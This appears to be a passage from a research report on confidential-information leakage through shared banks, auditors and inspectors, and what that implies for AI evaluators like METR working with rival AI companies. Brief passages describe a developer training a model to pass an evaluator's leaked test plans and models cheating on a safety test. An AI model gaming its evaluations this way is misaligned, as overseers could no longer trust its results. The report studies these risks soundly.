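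Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, studied credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. They used share prices to measure what the public knew. If a swap's price moved before the share price did, someone in the swap market probably knew something that shareholders didn't. Acharya and Johnson found significant movement of this kind, and more of it for companies that borrowed from more banks.

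This is good evidence that lenders' information reached the market, but weaker evidence that it crossed a barrier. A loan department worried about a borrower might have bought the insurance itself, trading on confidential information without telling anyone else in the bank.

Chen and Martin looked for leaks in analysts' forecasts instead of trades. Many banks employ analysts who publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and these analysts shouldn't know what the loan department knows. *Do Bank Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending* reports that their forecasts became more accurate for companies that borrowed from their bank, especially companies with more undisclosed bad news. This happened only when the bank was the lead arranger, which organises a loan from several lenders, and not when it merely participated. A leak could explain this pattern, because a lead arranger usually learns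 the most about the borrower. But a company may also choose a lead arranger that already knows it well, which would give the bank's analysts an advantage without any leak.

Other researchers have studied takeovers and large loans. Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov (2009) found that financial groups advising a bidder tended to hold shares in the target before the bid was announced. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) reviews several related studies. Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) found that advisers to takeover targets traded profitably before the deals. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors who took part in a loan earned unusually high returns on the borrower's shares around major changes to the loan's terms. Mooney's study of funds affiliated with targets' advisers covered 3,846 mergers and 10,803 mutual funds. Newswise presents it as a sign that banks' profit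 motive may conflict with keeping secrets.

Barbon and co-authors (2019) studied brokers, who learn about their clients' orders before the rest of the market. When a fund in trouble had to sell a lot of shares quickly, its broker's other clients tended to sell too, which made the fund's position worse. This case is closer to one AI company learning another's plans from a shared evaluator, because one client's secret reached other clients.

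### A study that found very little

In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, by contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little evidence that investment banks' clients took advantage of what the banks knew from advising on takeovers, selling new shares or lending. They tried several approaches, using records of trades by brokerage in the United States from 1997 to 2002. They also found little sign that the banks' own market-making desks, which buy and sell shares to serve customers, traded on these connections.

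Griffin and colleagues argued that their result casts doubt on studies with less detailed data, many of which rely on the holdings that large American investors report each quarter. For example, a fund owned by Alder's bank might report no Birch shares on 31 December and 100,000 on 31 March, and Alder might then announce the takeover on 10 April. The two reports would be the same whether the fund bought the shares in January, before Alder told the bank anything, or in late March, after a banker told the fund about the takeover.

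Studies of fund performance also give some reason to doubt that bank-owned funds regularly receive valuable secrets, because funds that did should do better than others. Emory (2013), in *Asset Management and Investment Banking (Digest Summary)*, summarises a study which found that funds owned by investment banks earned 0.46 percentage points less a year from 1990 to 2008, after adjusting for risk, than funds owned by other financial groups. *Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups* found that funds owned by commercial banks also underperformed, though less so in the United States, where performance was unrelated to measures of conflict with the bank's lending business.

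These comparisons don't rule out leaks. A fund could profit from a few tips but lose more through bad management or by buying shares to please the bank's clients. Massa and Rehman found signs of leakage mainly in fund families that performed poorly, perhaps because their managers had the most to gain from a tip.

### What German banks' trades reveal

Haselmann and colleagues have the most convincing evidence of leakage, partly because the objection about quarterly reports doesn't apply to their data. They combined the German financial regulator's records of every trade that banks make with the central bank's register of large loans. They studied 47 banks' trading in 618 German companies from 2012 to 2017, including about 168 million trades around 39,994 pieces of company news.

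Germany was a good place to study how much information crosses these barriers, because German companies traditionally have close ties to a main lender and German banks could still trade for their own profit. In the United States, the Volcker Rule bans most such trading by banks with insured deposits. European law protects banks with effective barriers much as the American rules do.

The researchers counted a bank as a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans. They looked at the bank's trades in the company's shares during the two weeks before news came out. They focused on unscheduled news, such as a sudden profit warning, because even an expert would struggle to predict it.

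Before good unscheduled news, relationship banks bought more of the company's shares than other banks did. The difference averaged about 0.002 per cent of all the company's shares, which would be roughly €44,000 worth at a company of average size in the sample. The average is small partly because it includes cases where a bank didn't trade. The relationship banks typically reversed these purchases within a month of the news.

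The pattern was strong when the news moved the share price by more than 2 per cent, and absent when the price moved less. Expertise would probably produce the opposite pattern, since experts should find it easier to predict news that doesn't surprise the market much.

The same bank also showed no significant advantage in the same company's shares before the lending relationship or after it. During the relationship, the advantage was about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the bank had probably just received new information.

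The best test used news that involved two companies, such as a merger or a legal dispute. For example, a bank might lend to Alder but not to Birch. If its traders are simply good at judging Birch, they should do well before all of Birch's news, but if they are learning Alder's secrets, they should do well only before news that also involves Alder. The researchers found the second pattern, with the probability of a well-timed trade in the non-borrower's shares about 20 percentage points higher before joint news and no higher before the non-borrower's other news.

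These results are hard to explain without a leak. A bank might assign better analysts to a company while it is a client, which could explain why the advantage ends when the loan does, but wouldn't explain the joint news. Banks also acquire shares when they fill customers' orders, so some well-timed purchases could reflect what customers knew. But the results were similar when the researchers excluded trades that banks had classified as market-making.

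### One estimate in plain numbers

The easiest result to interpret is about well-timed round trips. A round trip is well timed if the trader buys before good news and sells afterwards, or sells before bad news and buys back afterwards. A trader who decided each step by flipping a coin would get each one right half the time, so 25 per cent of their round trips would be well timed.

When banks traded both before and after unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2 per cent, those without a lending relationship made well-timed round trips 25.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. For banks with a lending relationship, the probability was 6.2 percentage points higher, or about 32 per cent.

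The 62 extra round trips understate how often traders had inside information, because some informed traders would have guessed correctly anyway. Suppose informed traders always get the round trip right and all others succeed 25.8 per cent of the time. Then about 83 of the 1,000 cases would have to involve a leak. All 83 would succeed, as would about 237 of the other 917, which gives the observed 320.

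On these assumptions, traders used a leaked secret in about one case in 12. The share of available secrets that leaked could be considerably higher, since loan officers don't know all of a company's news in advance. If they knew only a third of it, traders would have used about a quarter of the available secrets. But these figures cover only cases in which banks chose to trade, and the banks in the sample traded before about one piece of news in five. A trader with a tip is more likely to trade, so the rate across all news is probably lower.

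From 2014 to 2017, banks earned about €400,000 more per quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading another company's shares. Their trading in other companies' shares didn't make money on average. A stricter comparison, of the same bank and company with and without the loan, put the difference at about €800,000, though with less statistical certainty. The average relationship bank had 11 such borrowers in a given quarter, so it would have earned an extra €18 million to €35 million a year. Some of this extra profit may have innocent causes, but it is more than most of the penalties that American banks paid for weak barriers.

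### Leaks without a conversation

Haselmann and colleagues suggest that some of the information may have reached traders through risk managers. European and German rules require a bank to manage risk across the whole institution, so its risk managers see both its loans and its trades. They sit above the barrier, like the senior executives who worried American inspectors.

If the trading desk has bet heavily that Birch's shares will fall, and the loan department learns that Birch is about to announce excellent results, a risk manager can foresee a large loss. The manager can lower the limit on the traders' bet but is not allowed to tell them why. The traders then have to buy shares to close part of the bet, and may guess that good news is coming.

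The trading data fits this account. Relationship banks that had bet against a borrower bought its shares heavily before good news, and those that owned its shares sold before bad news. Loan officers talking directly to traders could have produced the same pattern, so Haselmann and colleagues don't treat it as proof. But the mechanism is plausible and could operate even if everyone tried to follow the rules. A manager at an evaluator who has seen all four companies' secrets could do something similar by telling the team at one company which weakness to look for first.

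Other results suggest that some traders knew they were doing something wrong. Relationship banks built their well-timed positions with an unusually large number of small trades. They also showed no significant advantage before news that moved the price by more than 10 per cent, and almost all the insider-trading prosecutions the German regulator disclosed in this period involved moves of that size. Traders may have avoided the cases most likely to attract attention. Both patterns could also have innocent explanations. Small trades affect the price less, and very large moves are rarer, so an advantage before them is harder to detect. But if traders were hiding their activity, prosecutions are a poor measure of how often barriers leak.

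Other traders seem to have suspected a leak. When relationship banks traded a borrower's shares privately, with a counterparty who knew who they were, they got worse prices than on an exchange, by a little over a fifth of the normal gap between buying and selling prices. Traders could thus protect themselves from a suspected leak without proving it, much as an AI company can show less to an evaluator it doesn't trust.

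### Can both sets of findings be right?

The German results and those of Griffin and colleagues are compatible because they mostly concern different recipients. Griffin and colleagues looked mainly at whether a bank's clients used its secrets, while Haselmann and colleagues looked at the bank's trading for itself. A bank that leaks to its own traders keeps all the profit, and no outsider learns of the leak. If it tips off a client, it has to rely on the client to reward it later and keep quiet. The studies also cover different countries and periods, and a bank's main lending relationships may give it more information than an occasional advisory job does.

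Leaks to a few favoured clients would also be hard to detect in an average across all clients. If one client in 50 received perfect tips and the other 49 guessed, the group would trade in the right direction 51 per cent of the time, which would be easy to mistake for chance.

The published studies may also exaggerate leakage. A paper that finds insider trading is more exciting than one that finds none, so researchers may be more likely to write it and journals to publish it. This is a reason to give the null result of Griffin and colleagues more weight than a simple count of papers would suggest. Such bias is less of a problem for the German study, whose separate tests mostly agree.

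The evidence makes it unlikely that banks' barriers stop nearly all leaks. It doesn't show that the barriers are useless, because none of these studies observed the same banks without them. If a bank let its loan officers and traders share everything, information would presumably leak in far more than one case in 12.

### A stricter barrier in Germany

A 2013 German law gave banks with very large trading businesses until July 2016 to move trading for their own profit into a subsidiary that was legally, financially and organisationally separate. Haselmann and colleagues found similar evidence of informed trading before and after the law.

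This result is discouraging, but it is a weak test of stricter barriers. The law exempted some kinds of trading, including trades that protected a bank against other risks, and gave banks discretion over how to classify the rest. Banks traded only slightly less for their own profit in 2017 than in 2015, so the law may not have changed much. The data also ends about 18 months after the deadline. And the law kept risk management central, so any information that passed through risk managers before could still do so. An evaluator that put its OpenAI and Anthropic teams into separate companies would have the same problem if one research director supervised both.

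### AI secrets have no share price

The German study depended on several records that happened to exist. The loan register showed when each bank was likely to have inside information. The regulator knew what every bank had bought or sold, when, and at what price. The inside information eventually became public, and the change in share price showed how much it had mattered. Together, this evidence let researchers detect leaks years later without a confession or a copied document.

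For AI evaluators, only the first of these is easy to reproduce. An evaluator knows when its staff were at Company A and when they moved to Company B, but a suggestion like Maya's leaves no trading record and has no market price to measure its value.

Company A might eventually publish its method, which would at least establish what Maya knew. Investigators would still have to get B's internal records and show that B's engineers hadn't thought of the idea themselves. Economists struggled to separate leaks from expertise even with millions of dated trades. The problem is worse in AI research because good researchers often have the same idea at about the same time.

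There are also too few cases to study AI evaluators in the same way. A researcher would need more than 800 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the German one (32 per cent against 25.8). No AI evaluator has completed close to 800 comparable engagements. A leak rate that would show up clearly across the German banking system could go unnoticed among evaluators for decades.

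Chen and Martin's method might transfer better than the others because it used dated forecasts instead of trades. If evaluators kept dated records of the technical advice they gave each company, an auditor could check whether the advice to B became suspiciously good after a visit to A. Maya's question about the grading scheme would be recorded with her name and the date. The auditor would need access to both companies' secrets to recognise the question as a possible leak.

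## Do companies lose secrets when they share an auditor or adviser with a rival?

Professionals often know several competitors' secrets. One accounting firm may audit two drug companies racing to develop the same treatment, and one investment bank may raise money for two airlines that fly the same routes. These firms are the closest commercial parallel to an AI evaluator because their clients' main fear is losing an advantage to a competitor, whereas in most of the SEC's cases the danger was that somebody would trade on the secret. Auditors also resemble evaluators because they work inside a company but have to report honestly to people outside it.

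### Why companies avoid their competitors' banks

A company that wants to sell new shares or bonds usually hires an investment bank, which investigates the company before finding buyers. In 1987 Citicorp asked its investment bank, First Boston, to withdraw from a similar job for a competitor, Manufacturers Hanover. First Boston denied that it had a conflict of interest, but Citicorp apparently didn't want to risk its information reaching Manufacturers Hanover.

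Citicorp's reaction seems typical. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2010) found that companies in the same industry avoid sharing an investment bank, but only when they compete for customers. The 2008 draft covers 12,016 sales of shares and bonds by 3,353 large American companies from 1975 to 2003. In a typical year, no more than 5 to 10 per cent of banks sold shares for two or more of the largest companies in an industry.

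With dozens of banks to choose from, competitors might use different ones by chance. Asker and Ljungqvist therefore looked at bank mergers, which can leave two competitors sharing a bank when neither chose to. The table gives the percentage of companies that hired a different bank for their next deal.

| What had happened to the company's bank | Companies selling shares | Companies selling bonds |
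|---|---|---|
| It merged with the bank of a top-three company in the same industry | 94% (17 of 18) | 86% (12 of 14) |
| It merged with a bank that had no large clients in the industry | 63% | 62% |
| It didn't merge | 50% | 63% |

The difference was still roughly 30 percentage points after adjusting for the bank's reputation and its history with the client. The second row matters because clients might leave after any merger just to avoid the disruption. The first row has very few cases, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

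Companies might also leave because they expect a shared bank to be too busy, or to help the other client take them over. To separate these worries from fear of a leak, Asker and Ljungqvist studied industries that the government deregulated. Before deregulation, two regional electricity companies, for example, couldn't take each other's customers. A shared bank could still have been too busy for one of them, but a leak would have done little damage. Companies in such industries showed no significant reluctance to share a bank before deregulation. Afterward, working for one of a company's three largest rivals cut a bank's chance of winning that company's share sale by about a third. The effect on bond sales was smaller and not statistically significant. Deregulation may also have made hostile takeovers more likely, so the test doesn't fully rule out fear of takeovers, but fear of leaks fits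 the results best.

In most versions of the analysis, a bank that had recently stopped working for a company's rival was 42 to 132 per cent more likely than other banks to win the company's work. For share sales, a bank that still served the rival was about 55 per cent less likely to win than one that had recently stopped. Part of the appeal of a rival's former bank is its general knowledge of the industry. But companies also seem to hope that it will tell them something about the rival, and to prefer a bank that no longer has a reason to tell the rival anything about them.

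Avoiding a rival's bank costs companies money. After deregulation, banks' fees for share sales rose by about 0.52 percentage points of the money raised, or $520,000 on a sale of $100 million. Asker and Ljungqvist suggest that fees rose because companies had fewer acceptable banks to choose from and couldn't easily leave their current bank, which might take what it knew to a competitor.

### Choosing among a few auditors

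Companies have much less choice of auditor. Eight accounting firms audited most large American companies in the 1980s, but mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four. When one of those mergers created Ernst & Young in 1989, the new firm had both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as clients. It dropped PepsiCo, reputedly because Coca-Cola insisted (Zhao, 2021, *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies*). Zhao also cites a survey in which most of the experienced audit partners remembered a client or potential client worrying about leaks to a competitor.

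Aobdia (2015) tested how much this worry affects companies' choices by looking at events that changed how damaging a leak would be. Three mergers of accounting firms, used in the same way as the bank mergers, made large companies more likely to leave an auditor that had just gained one of their rivals as a client. Cuts in import tariffs made some industries more competitive. After a large cut, the probability that two companies in the industry shared an auditor fell by about 2 percentage points; the average probability was 19 per cent.

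The third event was a 1994 change in Texas that made it harder to enforce noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Companies there became about 1 percentage point more likely to share an auditor with a rival, compared with an average of 22 per cent. Aobdia's explanation is that avoiding a rival's auditor does less to protect secrets when employees can take them to the rival. If so, AI companies whose researchers often move to competitors may worry less about a shared evaluator than their secrecy suggests.

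*Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2020) found that competitors were significantly less likely to share an audit partner, the person who leads the audit, when they had more to lose from a leak. This concern didn't stop them from using the same local office. When companies weren't worried about leaks, sharing a partner appeared to lower their fees and reduce errors in their accounts.

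Companies that behave this way are trying to avoid people like Maya. They seem to trust an accounting firm to keep two colleagues from sharing secrets, but not to keep one person from using what they already know.

### Does the competitor learn anything?

Companies that avoid a competitor's bank show that they fear a leak, but they could be wrong about the risk. A company with dozens of banks to choose from may avoid its competitor's bank even if the chance of a leak is tiny. Still, executives have some relevant experience, because when a banker gossips to them about other clients, they can guess that the banker gossips about them too.

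Aobdia's doctoral dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, found that companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than companies with different auditors. Similar companies may prefer the same auditor, so Aobdia also studied Arthur Andersen's clients, whose decisions became less alike after the firm collapsed and they had to find new auditors.

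This is good evidence that auditors influence their clients, but the influence needn't involve secrets. An auditor who recommends the same way of managing stock to every client will make those clients more alike. Accountants don't generally treat such expertise as confidential, even if they gained it while working for one client. Maya's question about the grading scheme could pass for general expertise too.

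Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026), in *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, found a related effect on patent citations. Among 162,483 pairs of American companies from 2000 to 2018, those that used the same local audit office cited 6.6 per cent more of each other's patents than comparable pairs did. When Andersen's collapse unexpectedly gave two companies the same office, their citations of each other rose by 6.0 per cent, but only after the new auditors had worked with them for some time.

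Patents are public, so Tian and colleagues conclude that auditors help clients recognise which published inventions are commercially useful, and don't pass on technical secrets. That is plausible, but an auditor may know that an invention is useful only because they have seen confidential sales figures. In AI, it would be even harder to separate advice about published work from leaking secrets. Researchers publish far more training methods than any company can try, so a competitor could save months by learning which ones OpenAI uses. An evaluator could reveal this just by recommending a published paper.

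Some evidence also suggests that companies benefit from hiring a competitor's former auditor. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found that companies that did so improved their operating performance and paid the auditor a higher fee. The higher fee suggests that they expected something valuable. But a company may change auditors as part of a wider shake-up, and the other changes might explain the better performance.

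### When buyer and target have the same auditor

Mergers provide a sharper test because the buyer wants a low price and the target's shareholders want a high one. If the auditor they share helps the buyer at the target's expense, it may have given the buyer the target's confidential information.

*Shared auditors in mergers and acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2016) found that buyers paid less for targets that had the same auditor as they did, which was the case in nearly a quarter of acquisitions of public companies. In an earlier manuscript (2014), which covers deals from 1985 to 2010, buyers paid on average 45.8 per cent more than the target's previous market value. This premium was about 4.2 percentage points lower when the two companies had the same auditor. An average target was worth about $850 million before the bid, so its shareholders would have received about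 $36 million less. On the day of the announcement, returns were 1.8 per cent lower for targets and 0.7 per cent higher for buyers than in other deals.

The effect was nearly twice as large when both companies used the same local office, and it was concentrated among small targets. Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest that auditors talk informally with their coworkers. An auditor also has a reason to favour the buyer, because the buyer will still need an audit next year, when the target no longer exists as a separate company. The effect weakened but didn't disappear after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditors' independence.

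Cai, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Common auditors in M&A transactions*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that share prices responded better to deals in which the buyer and target shared an auditor, especially when they used the same office of the audit firm or the buyer faced more uncertainty about the target. They argue that the auditor reduces this uncertainty, so managers choose better acquisitions. This doesn't require a leak, because accounts audited by the same firm may be easier to compare, and a buyer can learn a lot from the target's auditor with the target's permission.

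The two studies disagree most on whether the target's shareholders lose. Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on the premium or on the target's share price. If they are right, the buyer's gain may come from a better-chosen merger. Dhaliwal and colleagues think differences in the samples explain the disagreement.

Reduced uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the lower premium, because a buyer that is surer of what it is getting should be willing to pay slightly more. Dhaliwal and colleagues also found fewer competing bidders in these deals, as one would expect if the other bidders knew less. But deals with a shared auditor were more likely to go through, and shareholders might reasonably accept less money for a more certain sale. The researchers controlled for the distance between the companies and for shared directors and advisers, but they couldn't observe conversations. They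 consider their results consistent with breaches of confidentiality inside local offices, though not with widespread misconduct.

Some auditors probably used what they knew about small targets to help buyers. Cai and colleagues' results are evidence of lower uncertainty, but little evidence for or against leaks. After a merger, sharing knowledge about the target is beneficial. Ai, Myers and Schmardebeck (2020), in *Common Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that merged companies had better financial reporting when the buyer and target had used the same audit office.

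Competitors tolerate sharing an audit office, even though Dhaliwal and colleagues found the strongest signs of leakage there. The companies may underestimate what colleagues tell each other, or they may judge the risk worth taking. Leakage within an office matters for AI evaluators because they are small, so two METR researchers assigned to different AI companies may work together more closely than two accountants in a large audit office.

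### Why rivals still share

Still, sharing an auditor is common. About a fifth of the company pairs in Aobdia's samples had the same auditor, as would be expected if companies chose independently among five firms of equal size. The fear of leaks evidently isn't strong enough to make most rivals avoid sharing an auditor, partly because companies also prefer auditors who know their industry. Zhao cites a 2020 study by Bills and colleagues, which found that companies become more likely to share an auditor as their products become more similar, but less likely when a leak would be costly.

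Auditors' professional duties also offer some protection. The American accountants' code forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent. A breach can be expensive, and a client named Consolidata successfully sued the firm now called Grant Thornton over one. Few cases of one client's secrets reaching another have become public since then. Auditors have a much longer record than AI evaluators, but leaks may be missing from both records.

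Zhao found that companies may also rely on an auditor's reputation. Courts in some American states can stop employees from joining a competitor if they would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. When a state adopted this rule, companies with trade secrets became less likely to use the same audit office as their competitors, presumably because secrets were now less likely to leak through job changes, which made a leak through the auditor matter more. But if both companies used one of the largest accounting firms, they became more likely to share an office. Zhao thinks this is because large firms have more to lose from a scandal or lawsuit. A nonprofit evaluator depends just as much on its reputation, but it couldn't pay much compensation for a leak.

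Some investors may prefer that competing companies share an auditor. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) reports Young Hoon Kim's finding that companies in the same industry were 4.2 per cent more likely to share an auditor if they had an investor in common. Kim argues that this can improve audits. An investor that owns shares in both companies also loses less if one learns the other's secrets. A shared auditor can also make companies more willing to trust each other. In *Common Auditors in Supply Chain Relationships and the Provision of Trade Credit*, Lisic, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that suppliers gave more credit to customers who used the same auditor, and concluded that trust was the most likely reason.

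Sometimes an auditor can't do its job without using another client's secret. Grant Thornton reportedly questioned whether one client would ever be paid for its goods, because it had learned that the buyer, also a client, couldn't pay. If it had kept quiet, it would have approved accounts it believed were wrong. An evaluator such as METR could face the same problem if it learned at Anthropic that models can easily cheat on a certain safety test, and then found that OpenAI was relying on that test. A strict barrier would require METR to accept evidence it knew was weak.

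### What this predicts for AI companies

AI companies will probably accept shared evaluators in most cases, as four of them have with METR, because there are few good ones. If they behave like audit clients, they will object to individual people more often than to whole organisations, and OpenAI can already reject members of Transluce's team. But if colleagues do discuss their work informally, assigning different people to each company won't be enough to protect secrets.

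Companies are less likely to demand exclusivity while evaluators are so scarce. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, has said that companies rule out auditors who work for their main competitors or for companies developing rival technologies. Under that rule, an evaluator that worked for one leading AI developer would be ruled out by all the others. An investment bank may agree to serve only one company in an industry because it can find clients in other industries, but an AI evaluator would be giving up most of its work. A nonprofit that wants to compare risks across the industry has even more reason to refuse. Companies may get exclusivity in other ways, such as by buying the supplier. They may also leave a supplier that gets too close to a competitor, as Google planned to do with Scale AI.

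Withholding information is the easiest response and the hardest for outsiders to see. Ordinary audit clients do it too, though not necessarily because they fear competitors. Research described by the Smith School of Business found that employees filter what auditors see before an audit begins, helped by knowing the business better than the auditors do. A financial auditor that can't get enough evidence can refuse to approve the accounts, which is a serious problem for a public company. METR can tell readers that its access was limited, but an AI company can usually tolerate that disclosure.

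Researchers should be able to test whether fear of competitors explains what AI companies withhold. If it does, OpenAI should show less to an evaluator that also works with Anthropic than to an equally trusted one that doesn't, and the difference should shrink after a model's release, when its secrets are worth less. If OpenAI withholds the same material from both, it is probably worried about something else, such as bad publicity or hackers. Evaluators could help by publishing what they asked for and didn't get, as Transluce plans to do.

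Some companies will also be more cautious than others about sharing an evaluator. The company with the best training methods has the most to lose, while a company that is behind may hope to learn from the evaluator. The evidence from banks and auditors suggests that the trailing company would be particularly interested in evaluators who had just worked for the leader. It could hire them openly for their expertise and never ask about their previous client.

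## What happened when inspectors and government advisers misused confidential access?

Anthropic prefers to compare its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, the government inspectors who work full-time inside the largest US banks. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedding "has precedent in the banking industry" (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Examiners as a profession see the secrets of many competing banks, so their record is relevant here, although they work under laws that don't apply to METR.

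Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank supervision who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, considers supervising banks and evaluating AI fundamentally different jobs. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports her point that supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. An AI evaluator can only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the cybersecurity company XBOW tests unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that evaluators have no veto.

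Hill's objection is mainly about safety, but the difference in power also affects secrecy. A bank can't dismiss examiners it no longer trusts, so it depends on the law to protect its secrets. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but that threat only deters leaks Anthropic might discover.

### The rules that bind a bank examiner

Most of what an examiner learns counts as confidential supervisory information. The New York Fed, the regional branch of the Federal Reserve that supervises many of the largest banks, quoted the definition in a court filing. That definition includes anything derived from or related to an examination report, and any document prepared for a Reserve Bank's use. The New York Fed applied it to its own staff's emails about a bank and to papers Goldman Sachs had handed over.

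The Fed's rules also bind outsiders who receive the information, so anyone who uses it without permission breaks the law, even if somebody else leaked it. A contract between Anthropic and METR binds only those two, so if a secret reached OpenAI, Anthropic would have to rely on more general laws, such as trade secret law.

Some leaks are crimes. Section 1906 of title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids an examiner, "public or private", to disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans without permission. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1906*. The section doesn't cover other secrets, such as a bank's plans for a new credit card. The Trade Secrets Act covers many of these by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. That Act would cover staff at the US Center for AI Standards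 and Innovation, but not METR's.

Examiners also generally can't own shares in the banks they supervise, and they commit a crime if they accept a loan or gift from a bank they have examined, with exceptions for ordinary credit cards and home mortgages. Anthropic asks its evaluators not to hold its equity, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). These limits are similar, but a METR employee who ignored them could be fired rather than prosecuted.

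The restriction on later jobs is narrow. For a year after leaving the regulator, a senior examiner can't take paid work at a bank he was recently responsible for examining. If he does, he risks a financial penalty and an industry ban of up to five years. Congress wanted to stop banks from rewarding lenient examiners with jobs. Only the duty of secrecy protects a bank if its examiner goes straight to its main competitor, which is the move that would worry an AI company most.

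### KPMG and the "grocery list"

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that inspects accounting firms under the SEC's supervision. Each year it closely reviews a sample of every large firm's audits. It keeps the sample secret until shortly before the inspection so that the firm can't improve the files first.

In 2014, KPMG received about twice as many negative comments in these inspections as its competitors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*. KPMG set out to improve its results, partly by hiring people from the PCAOB.

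One of them, Brian Sweet, joined KPMG in 2015. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by a watchdog group, describes his first week. On his first day, KPMG executives took him to lunch and pressed him about the PCAOB's plans. On the second day, his boss's boss noted his reluctance and told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On the fourth day, Sweet told his boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the PCAOB would inspect and had taken documents with him. Whittle came to Sweet's office that evening and asked for the list. David Middendorf, who ran the department responsible for the quality of KPMG's audits, also got the list.

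Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, followed Sweet to KPMG that summer. SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules* reports that she recused herself from PCAOB work on KPMG while looking for a job there, as she should have. But recusal alone doesn't stop someone from sharing confidential information, and prosecutors said she was passing some to KPMG before she left the PCAOB, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

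After Holder left the PCAOB, she needed a source who still worked there. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a former colleague, gave her some of that year's inspection selections. She gave them to Sweet, who passed them to Middendorf, Whittle and others. KPMG then secretly reviewed the selected audits again. Its staff strengthened the paperwork and in some cases did audit work they hadn't done the first time. The group agreed to keep this within a "circle of trust" and gave the partners in charge of those audits a false explanation for the new reviews.

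In January 2017 Wada, whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion, left Holder a voicemail about a "grocery list". He gave her the preliminary selections for 2017 and his résumé, and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG. He gave her the complete list in February.

The scheme ended because a KPMG partner learned too early that the PCAOB would inspect one of her audits, and reported it. By then KPMG had been receiving confidential lists for about two years. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that the PCAOB had noticed the leaks.

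In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Holder, Sweet, Whittle and another KPMG executive, David Britt, pleaded guilty. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

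An AI developer could misuse an evaluator's plans in much the same way. If it knew which tests METR would run, it could train its model to pass them. METR's results would then mean very little, even though no competitor had lost a secret.

### Why the KPMG convictions didn't last

Wire fraud is a scheme to take money or property by deception, using electronic communications. Prosecutors therefore had to show that the PCAOB's lists were property. The trial judge accepted this because the PCAOB had spent time and resources creating them.

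David Blaszczak, a consultant, passed a federal health agency's confidential plans for new rules to people at a hedge fund. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld wire fraud convictions in the case. The following year the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States*, about officials who had closed traffic lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor. The Court held that the officials had abused their power to regulate traffic but had not taken property. It then told the Second Circuit to reconsider Blaszczak's case.

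By then the Justice Department had changed its view of what counts as property. In December 2022 the Second Circuit deferred to that view and held that the health agency's information about its upcoming rules wasn't property under the wire fraud law.

In July 2023 prosecutors in the KPMG case filed the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, along with a concession that the lists had value only "in the exercise of regulatory power". They asked the court to send the case back so that they could drop the charges. The court agreed on 5 December (Auditor Liability Bulletin, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023). The trial judge threw out more of the convictions in February 2024 (Jarvis, *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*, 2024) and Holder's in March.

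Holder had also pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge that the *Blaszczak* ruling didn't affect. The judge erased that conviction as well, because he thought it unjust to leave Holder worse off for pleading guilty when a jury had acquitted Middendorf and Wada of the same charge. She had already served eight months in prison, while Middendorf and Wada had been free on bail throughout their appeals.

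The convictions failed because the government had prosecuted a breach of confidence under a law about property, not because a court found that the lists hadn't leaked.

These rulings don't apply straightforwardly to AI evaluators. Most of the information METR holds belongs to companies, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as the newspaper's property. A training method worth months of research is much more likely to count as property than a list of upcoming inspections. METR's own test plans are harder to classify, because METR is a nonprofit corporation like the PCAOB but has no regulatory power. A *Blaszczak* defence would probably be strongest in a case about a government institute's test plans.

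### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed's documents

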